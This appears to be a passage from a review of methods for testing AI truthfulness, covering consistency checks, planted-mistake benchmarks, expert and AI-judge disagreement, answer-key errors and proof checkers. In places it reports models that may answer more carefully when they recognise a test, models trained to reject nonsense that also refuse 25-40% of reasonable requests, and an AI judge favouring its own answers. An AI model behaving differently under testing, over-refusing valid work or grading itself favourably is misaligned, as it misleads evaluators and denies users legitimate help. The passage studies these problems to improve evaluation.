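- **Negation:** the probabilities that an event will and will not happen must add up to 1.
- **Rewording:** two versions of the same question should get the same probability.
- **Steady change:** some quantities can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Everest.
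- **Bayes' rule:** for two events A and B, $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$.

For negation, the size of a violation is

$$\left| P(A) - \bigl(1 - P(\text{not } A)\bigr) \right|$$

A model that gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening has a violation of 0.3. Each of the other rules has its own measure, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers called any violation above 0.2 strong.

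| Rule | GPT-3.5, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Steady change | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Language models can give different answers to the same question by chance, so the researchers also asked identical questions repeatedly. Chance explained less than 20% of the strong violations. GPT-4 was much more consistent than GPT-3.5 except on Bayes' rule, the most complicated of the four, which suggests that harder rules might still reveal errors in better models.

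Fluri and colleagues also tested legal decisions. They gave GPT-3.5 the criminal records of 1,560 suspects, along with versions that were clearly better or worse, and asked whether to grant bail. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to a suspect but would have granted it if the record had been worse. A smaller model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. When the researchers reworded the fact that this model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped.

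These checks test only whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, so a false answer can pass all of them if the model gives it consistently. Suppose a model gives the false claim "Paxlovid is safe with verapamil" a probability of 95%, however the tester words it, and gives the opposite claim 5%. The model passes both checks because the two probabilities add up to 100% and rewording doesn't change them.

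Linked questions are harder to pass. The tester could ask whether Paxlovid contains ritonavir, whether ritonavir inhibits the enzyme CYP3A4, and whether the body uses CYP3A4 to break down verapamil. A model that says yes to all three will have trouble explaining why Paxlovid and verapamil are safe to take together. Someone who knows pharmacology has to write these questions, but a layperson can then spot the conflict. The model would still pass if it also answered one of the three questions wrong.

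Training a model to pass one check may not help with the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Rewarding consistency could also produce a model that repeats the same false answer more reliably.

### Could models recognise the tests?

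A model that recognises a trick question may answer it more carefully than it would answer a real user's question. Models do better when they are warned. Petrov and colleagues found that telling DeepSeek V3.1 to check whether a problem was correct before solving it cut its rate of false proofs by 34.1 points. Permission to refuse had a similar effect on GPT-4 in the medical study. Both cues were explicit, so these results are not evidence that models notice tests by themselves, but they show how misleading test scores could be if models did.

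A related problem is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. All of BullshitBench's questions are available online. BrokenArXiv reduces this risk by drawing on newly published papers.

To control for the model recognizing a test, a tester could present each falsehood in two ways. The user could ask only whether Paxlovid's lack of interaction with verapamil makes it a good choice, or mention the same false claim in passing in a long message about packing for a trip. If the model corrects the claim only in the first version, its score on the bare question poorly predicts how it responds to real users. The model might also miss the claim because the longer message is distracting, so the tester should repeat the comparison with a mistake no one would use as a trick question, such as a wrong day of the week.

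### Do planted mistakes resemble natural ones?

Test designers usually choose mistakes that models are likely to miss. Alansari and Luqman (2026) built the 827 Arabic questions in *HalluScore* partly by trying candidates on several models and keeping those most likely to cause hallucinations. Petrov and colleagues discarded falsehoods that were too easy, which left relatively few algebra problems because altered inequalities are often simple to disprove.

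This kind of selection helps find weaknesses, but the resulting failure rate is not a valid estimate of how often the model fails in ordinary use. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong and the designer keeps only those 50. The same model's failure rate rises from 5% to nearly 100%.

Planted mistakes can also be too artificial. A language model that corrupts a theorem may leave traces in the wording that let another model spot the mistake without understanding the mathematics. Cheng and colleagues tried to prevent this by making each false statement differ as little as possible from its true counterpart.

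The best control for a test that uses planted mistakes is a second set of mistakes that people really made, taken from users' messages or from the history of a subject. BrokenArXiv includes some of these, because part of its method is to restate a conjecture that a new paper has disproved. If models rank in the same order on planted and natural mistakes, the planted ones are good enough for comparing models, even if the failure rates differ. To estimate how often users receive false answers, a developer would also need to know how often their messages contain such mistakes.

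### Users who are right

A model that contradicts everyone would get a perfect score on a test made up entirely of falsehoods. This applies to BullshitBench, where every question is nonsense, and to BrokenArXiv. Training models to score well on such tests may teach them to reject correct claims too.

Chen and colleagues looked for this effect after training two models to refuse illogical requests. On a new set of cancer drugs, GPT-4o mini's refusals of such requests rose from 12% to 100%. They then tested both models on 20 reasonable requests, including some based on real drug recalls. GPT-4o mini complied with 15 and Llama 3 8B with 12. The researchers consider this a good balance because the models always explained their refusals, but refusing 25% to 40% of reasonable requests would be a serious problem in practice. With only 20 requests, the true rates are very uncertain.

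In a larger test, Cheng and colleagues trained Euston on equal numbers of true and false statements and rewarded only correct verdicts, so a model that rejected everything would have earned half the reward. Even so, the share of true statements that Euston rejected rose from 38.5% to 51.5%. The original model often ran out of space before it reached a verdict, so this rise may support the objection less strongly than it appears to. The published figures imply the following breakdown.

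| Verdict | True statements, before and after training | False statements, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 21%, 48.5% | 26.5%, 20.5% |
| Rejected | 38.5%, 51.5% | 38%, 79% |
| No verdict | 40.5%, 0% | 35.5%, 0.5% |

When the original model reached a verdict on a true statement, it rejected the statement about 65% of the time. Euston rejected 51.5%, so training made its verdicts on true statements more accurate. But Euston nearly always gives a verdict, so someone who submits a correct theorem is more likely than before to be told it is false.

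Including true statements also changes how large the improvement looks. On a benchmark made up only of false statements, the model's score for disproving them rose from 40.4% to 86.9%, a gain of 46.5 points that the researchers themselves distrust. A better measure is the difference between the shares of false and true statements that the model rejects:

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{false}) - P(\text{reject} \mid \text{true})$$

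This is zero for a model that rejects everything, because both shares are 100%. It rose from −0.5 points to 27.5 points with training.

Tests of conversation need the same control. Sharma and colleagues included prompts in which the user hesitantly suggests the right answer. After such a prompt, a model should keep its first answer if it was right and often change it if it was wrong. Tests that use nonsense questions should also include sensible questions with the same technical terms. For open-ended conversations, which have no fixed answer, the tester can first label whether the user's claim is valid, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did.

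A developer reading the result should also consider the test's balance of true and false claims, because most of what users say is presumably correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements are false. At its test rates, Euston would reject about 40 of them (79%) but also 489 of the 950 true ones, so only about 7.5% of its rejections would be justified.

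## Where the correct answer comes from: experts, AI judges, proofs and later events

Any test that scores responses against an answer key will score some of them wrongly if the key contains mistakes. If a key wrongly listed Paxlovid as safe with verapamil, a model would lose a point for warning the patient and gain one for reassuring her. The key may come from a specialist, an AI judge or a program that checks proofs, but some questions can't be scored until later events settle the answer.

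### Experts near a topic and experts in it

An expert may know a field well but not the exact topic of a question. A cardiologist who knows verapamil, for example, may never have prescribed Paxlovid. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested whether this gap affects experts' judgments. They hired five experts, four of them with doctorates, to judge long reports that AI systems had written in answer to research questions, mostly in computer science. In one condition, four of the experts chose existing questions in or near their field. In the other, all five wrote questions on topics they knew intimately. Among other tasks, the experts marked paragraphs that did not address the question, and an AI judge did the same.

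The researchers then picked 20 reports on which expert and judge had disagreed most and asked the experts to reconsider 151 disagreements, showing them the judge's reasoning where it was available. The experts could keep their verdict, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. They kept their verdict 15 to 17% of the time, both on their own topics and on questions they had merely chosen. They switched to the judge's verdict more often on the chosen questions, and called the difference subjective more often on their own topics (p = 0.004).

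Deferring may have been sensible, since a good explanation can teach a reader something about a neighbouring subject. But the study did not establish who was right, so we can't tell whether the experts learned something or gave in to a confident explanation. The p-value also treats the 151 decisions as independent, although only five people made them. And those people were judging relevance rather than truth. The result is suggestive, and it fits the earlier trials in which people with less knowledge moved toward a model's answer.

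Detailed scoring by experts is expensive. Scoring three reports took about 90 minutes, which costs roughly $47 at the experts' average pay of $31 an hour.

### Error and legitimate disagreement

Experts may also disagree with one another. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 model answers to invented messages, written as if from people in distress. The psychiatrists practised with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then worked independently. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight qualities, and a common rule of thumb calls anything below 0.40 poor. Even for correctness, which the instructions defined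 as conformity with clinical evidence, it was 0.20.

These figures may overstate the disagreement. If most answers are similar in quality, small differences between raters account for most of the variation in scores. On a five-point scale, ratings were on average about half a point from the three psychiatrists' mean. But disagreement was largest where it matters most, on answers that risked reinforcing psychotic hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and smallest on answers about ADHD.

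The ratings for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" show how such disagreement can arise. One psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. They disagreed about what an AI should say to someone in distress, and since neither had misread the answers, rereading them would not settle it.

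Jafari and colleagues conclude from interviews that the disagreement as a whole reflects different clinical philosophies rather than mistakes. Their conclusion is convincing for disclaimers but less so for correctness, because they did not check the ratings against the clinical evidence, and people can give coherent reasons for a mistaken rating. Experts' accounts of their own judgements are also incomplete. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model to imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals. For seven of the nine, adding the expert's stated criteria to the background information made the model worse at predicting that expert's scores.

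Asking which fact would change each expert's mind is a better way to separate error from legitimate disagreement. Suppose two pharmacists rate an answer that tells a patient to avoid Paxlovid while she takes verapamil. The first rejects it because he believes the drugs don't interact, an error that a reference work can correct. The second knows about the interaction but would rather lower the verapamil dose and monitor the patient's blood pressure. If both pharmacists accept the same facts and still disagree, the answer key should record two acceptable answers.

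Averaging treats the two cases alike. If one psychiatrist gives an answer a 4 and another gives it a 2, a reward model trained on the average learns to predict a 3, which neither of them thought was right. A developer can sometimes avoid this by deciding the policy and putting it in the instructions, such as whether every answer needs a reminder that it comes from an AI. The psychiatrists' ratings would then measure whether answers follow a known rule, though this would not show which psychiatrist is right.

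Experts agree much more when the question is factual and they have a reference answer. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) asked six medical experts to mark models' answers to open-ended exam questions right or wrong. On a shared set of control items, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.92, though only after the researchers removed one outlier. Even so, 167 of the 1,200 samples were unusable because the expert considered the question invalid, often for being unclear or outdated. Converting multiple-choice questions to an open format may have caused some of these problems, but official exams also go out of date as medicine changes.

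### AI judges against specialists

An AI judge can grade thousands of answers for less money than a few hours of a specialist's time. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, tested how well such judges replace specialists. They collected 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, and generated answers with OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without knowing which system had written each answer, 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, ease of verification and completeness. The three general-purpose models judged the same pairs.

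The AI judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best but ranked the other systems differently. The study measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. Four systems form six pairs, so ranking them on five qualities means ordering 30 pairs. If there were no ties, the published averages correspond to the following counts.

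| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the same order as the physicians' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

Tossing a coin would get about 15 right. GPT-5.5 did worse, largely because it favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. The physicians ranked those answers last on all five qualities. Combining the three judges did not remove the problem, and the combination did worse than Gemini or Claude alone.

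GPT-5.5 may have preferred its own answers because they were short rather than because it wrote them. They were the shorter of the two in 83% of comparisons, so any judge that likes short answers would favour them. The physicians may have preferred longer answers. On accuracy, every system won more often than it lost when its answer was the longer one. Longer answers may have contained more correct information, but the physicians took a median of about two minutes per submission, which left little time to look anything up. Physicians who saw the same pair also agreed only modestly, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the qualities and 0.09 on ease of verification.

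The physicians' ranking is therefore a better standard than the AI judges' rankings, but it does not show which answers were true. OpenEvidence also ran the survey, the questions came from its own users, and only 1.8% of the physicians it contacted responded. These are good reasons to doubt OpenEvidence's large lead over the other systems. They matter less for the comparison between judges, because the AI judges mostly agreed that OpenEvidence was best and differed on the systems below it.

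AI judges may also be too lenient. In a follow-up by Hwang and colleagues, 15 researchers in AI and language processing checked whether the cited sources fully supported 80 claims. An AI judge agreed with them 69% of the time. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher considered not fully supported. The judge in Lasik and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, accepted 270 of 743 exam answers, while the experts accepted 220. Its published agreement with the experts was 0.65 after correcting for chance, which implies that it accepted about 83 answers they rejected and rejected about 33 they accepted. It relied more than the experts did on overlap in wording with the reference answer, and it often missed errors elsewhere in the text. If a developer used such a judge for training, a model could earn reward for answers that contain the expected phrase surrounded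 by made-up claims.

### Agreement with non-experts

Developers often validate an AI judge by showing that it agrees with human raters. If the raters are not experts, this agreement is weak evidence that the judge can recognise the truth. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. The raters and the judge both accept all 80 and reject the same 4 of the 20 wrong ones. They agree on every answer, so even a measure of agreement that corrects for chance gives a perfect score. But both have accepted 16 of the 20 wrong answers, a false approval rate of 80%.

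If each had caught four wrong answers that the other missed, they would still agree on 92 of the 100. Human raters and AI judges are quite likely to miss the same errors, because many of the judges were trained partly on people's preferences, and a fluent falsehood can mislead both. A judge instructed to reward agreement with the user might match the raters even better.

An AI judge that often agrees with non-experts can predict what they will like, which is useful for studying tone or layout. To test whether it recognises errors better than they do, a developer needs answers that non-experts have accepted and specialists have rejected. The share of these answers that the judge also rejects is its detection rate for errors that non-experts miss. A judge that had only learned the non-experts' preferences would reject few of them.

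Comparing AI judges with moderately knowledgeable experts can also make the judges look better than they are. Hwang and colleagues found that their AI judge's overall scores agreed with the experts' on 66.7% of comparisons for questions near the experts' fields and 58.7% for questions on their own topics. With only 60 and 75 comparisons, the difference could be chance. The researchers suggest that experts in nearby fields are a reasonable standard for judges meant to simulate general users. That makes sense for measuring what users prefer, but not for checking whether a claim is true, since general users are the people who need protecting from claims they cannot check.

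### When a true answer counts as a hallucination

An AI judge can be too strict if the answer key is short. Suppose the question is which enzyme ritonavir inhibits, the key contains only "CYP3A4", and a model replies "CYP3A4, which also breaks down verapamil". The addition is true, so a judge that flags only falsehoods should accept it, but a judge that flags anything the key does not support would count it as a hallucination.

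In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. Three small models each answered the same 300 questions from three well-known datasets, and a person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, using outside sources where the answer key was not enough. A second person labelled 300 of the answers and agreed closely with the first (0.81 after correcting for chance). Seven AI judges then labelled the answers under different instructions.

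GPT-5.4's verdicts depended heavily on its instructions. The table shows its verdicts on the 300 answers by Mistral-7B, 153 of which the human annotator considered hallucinations.

| Instruction to GPT-5.4 | Correct answers marked as hallucinations | Hallucinations missed | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the key | 144 of 147 | 0 of 153 | 0.02 |
| Look for contradictions and false claims | 40 of 147 | 17 of 153 | 0.62 |

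Under the first instruction, GPT-5.4 called 297 of the 300 answers hallucinations, so it caught every real one but was useless as a judge. Claude Opus 4.7's agreement on the same answers barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.71, apparently because it applied the first instruction less literally. A more capable judge is therefore not necessarily safer when the instruction is ambiguous.

To check the explanation, the researchers removed the extra material from answers and had the judge assess them again. The share of correct answers that the judge marked as hallucinations fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. A model trained with the strict instruction would learn to give bare answers, because each additional sentence could lower its reward but never raise it. Matching the source is the right standard for summarising a document, but an answer key of one or two words cannot support much of what a helpful answer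 to a general question would say.

The human labels have their own limits, since nearly all the results depend on one annotator's verdicts and the researchers did not record how often the annotators looked beyond the key. But the annotator's mistakes would have to be very common to explain a difference as large as the one for GPT-5.4.

### Errors in the answer key

Suppose a test has 100 questions with two options each, and the key is wrong on 10 of them. A perfect model scores 90%, because it loses a point whenever it contradicts a mistake in the key. A model that repeats some of the key's mistakes can score higher.

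| Model | Right where the key is right | Right where the key is wrong | Actual accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 90% |
| Makes unrelated mistakes | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 82% |
| Repeats the key's mistakes | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 100% |

The last two models are equally accurate, but their scores differ by 18 points. A model may repeat the answer key's mistakes because it saw the key in its training data, or because it and the question's author learned the same misconception from the same textbooks. Non-expert judges who share the misconception cannot reveal the problem.

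Unrelated mistakes do less damage to comparisons between models. If $a$ is a model's accuracy, $e$ is the share of wrong entries in a two-option key, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, then the expected score is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

When 10% of the key's answers are wrong ($e = 0.1$), models that are 90% and 80% accurate score 82% and 74%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the order stays the same. A score above $1-e$ is a warning sign, because a model can only reach it by matching some of the key's mistakes. A model that scores 95% here must have matched at least half of them.

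Even answer keys written by leading specialists can contain this many errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, commissioned from expert mathematicians and had other experts vet. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. The corrected version came out on 12 June and addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, according to systems-analysis.ru.

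The problems can take a specialist hours or days to solve, which explains why the errors got in and why few readers could have noticed them. Scores rose after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to the summary of Epoch's posts in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. One would expect this if the errors had affected all the models about equally. But anyone who had used the old scores to estimate how much mathematics the models could do would have underestimated it.

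### What a proof checker certifies

A person or a model can write a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved. The check does not depend on anyone's opinion of the argument or on how confident or elegant it is, so making a mistake persuasive does not help it pass.

Ordinary written proofs do not have this protection. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it noted that their correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". In October 2026 it released 722 mathematical manuscripts, only some of them formally checked. If each took a specialist ten hours to review, the whole collection would take more than 7,000 hours.

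A proof checker verifies only that the formal statement follows from the assumptions. Someone still has to confirm that the statement means what the author claims. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which is unsolved, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose the formal definition of a prime mistakenly includes every odd number. The statement is then easy to prove, because any even number $n$ equals $1 + (n-1)$ and both parts are odd. The checker would rightly accept this proof, but the actual conjecture would remain unsolved.

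Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. A reader who sees only "formally verified" on a manuscript would notice neither fault. Comparing a formal statement with the intended claim is usually far less work than checking a long proof. But the person comparing them must know both the subject and the formal language, and must read the definitions as well as the final line.

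The risk is greater if the same model writes both the statement and the proof. Rewarding the model for any pair that the checker accepts would favour statements that are accidentally easy to prove, much as rewarding approval favours answers that only look right. A developer can prevent this by having a specialist finalise the formal statement before the model starts.

Passing a proof checker also doesn't show that a result is new. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in summer 2026, an internal model found the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main result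 for these problems for at least a decade. That claim could be wrong even if all the proofs are valid, and the checker has no access to the literature needed to test it.

Verified successes also do not give a success rate. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve. Ten correct proofs from ten attempts would be very different from ten from a thousand, particularly for a user who has no checker for their own problem.

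A proof checker cannot verify the answers to most questions that people ask models. One could formalise the rule that two drugs interact if one inhibits the enzyme that breaks down the other, and prove that Paxlovid interacts with verapamil. But the proof would rest on the premise that ritonavir, a drug in Paxlovid, inhibits the enzyme CYP3A4, and that premise came from laboratory and clinical studies.

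### Waiting for the event

Fluri and colleagues tested forecasts only for consistency, but a tester who can wait for the events can also compare the forecasts with what happened. Like a formal proof, this check does not depend on how well the model argued.

A common measure is the Brier score. If a model gives an event probability $p$, its score is $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it does not, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

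$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when $p$ equals $q$. A model therefore gets its best expected score by forecasting the probability that its evidence supports. Exaggerating the confidence of a forecast to impress a rater makes the expected score worse.

A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was, because an event with a forecast of 70% should fail to happen 30% of the time. With 100 independent forecasts of 70%, the share that come true will typically differ from 70% by about 4.6 percentage points through chance alone. That many forecasts are enough to detect a model whose 70% forecasts come true only half the time, but not one whose forecasts come true 65% of the time.

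The main drawback of checking answers against later events is delay. A question about the next five years will have an answer only after developers have replaced the model several times. Testers therefore tend to use questions that resolve within weeks or months, and skill at these may not carry over to longer-range questions. Asking about past events is quicker, but the outcome may be in the model's training data, or the model may find it with a search.

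As with formal proofs, someone has to word the question properly. "Will the treatment work?" needs a definition of "work", a date and a judge for doubtful cases, who may be a non-expert or an AI. Outcomes can also mislead when they depend on the advice. A patient who heeds a warning and avoids Paxlovid will not have the drop in blood pressure that would confirm the warning. Another may take both drugs on a model's false assurance and feel fine, because a dangerous combination does not harm everyone. Judging the advice by outcomes would require many patients and a fair comparison group, which is how researchers establish drug interactions.

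### Building a more reliable key

The first step is to find an expert on the specific question, rather than on the field in general. One way to do this is to have experts write questions about their own work, as Hwang and colleagues did. This limits the test to what those experts study, so a developer that wants broad coverage needs many of them.

Experts should record their verdicts before they discuss the item or see a model's assessment of it. Suppose three experts are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes on a yes-or-no question. The majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. If they discuss the question beforehand and all follow whoever speaks first, they are right 80% of the time, and every verdict looks unanimous. Discussion afterwards is still useful for checking whether a disagreement comes from a factual mistake.

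Publishing each expert's verdict lets users of the key see which entries to trust. In the same example, all three experts agree on 52% of items, and those verdicts are right more than 98% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Real experts share some misconceptions, so their unanimous verdicts will be less reliable than in the example, but a split is still a good reason to recheck an item. Reports of agreement should also state which systems the experts compared. Hwang and colleagues' experts agreed 73% of the time when comparing a strong system with a weak one, and 55% of the time when comparing the two best.

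Finally, testers should re-examine items on which strong models contradict the key. Reviewers should see both answers without knowing which came from the key. But checking only those items introduces a bias. Suppose a key for 1,000 two-option questions has 100 mistakes, and a model contradicts the key on 120 questions. The key is wrong on 60 of these, and the model is wrong on the other 60. The key's remaining 40 mistakes go unchecked because the model makes them too.

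| | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the key | 100 | 40 |
| Model's score | 88% | 94% |
| Model's actual accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The audit removes most of the mistakes, but the ones left all raise the model's score, so a score that was 2 points too low becomes 4 points too high. To correct for this, the auditors can also check a random sample of the 880 questions on which the model and the key agree. In a sample of 200, they should find about nine shared mistakes, enough for a rough estimate of how many remain.
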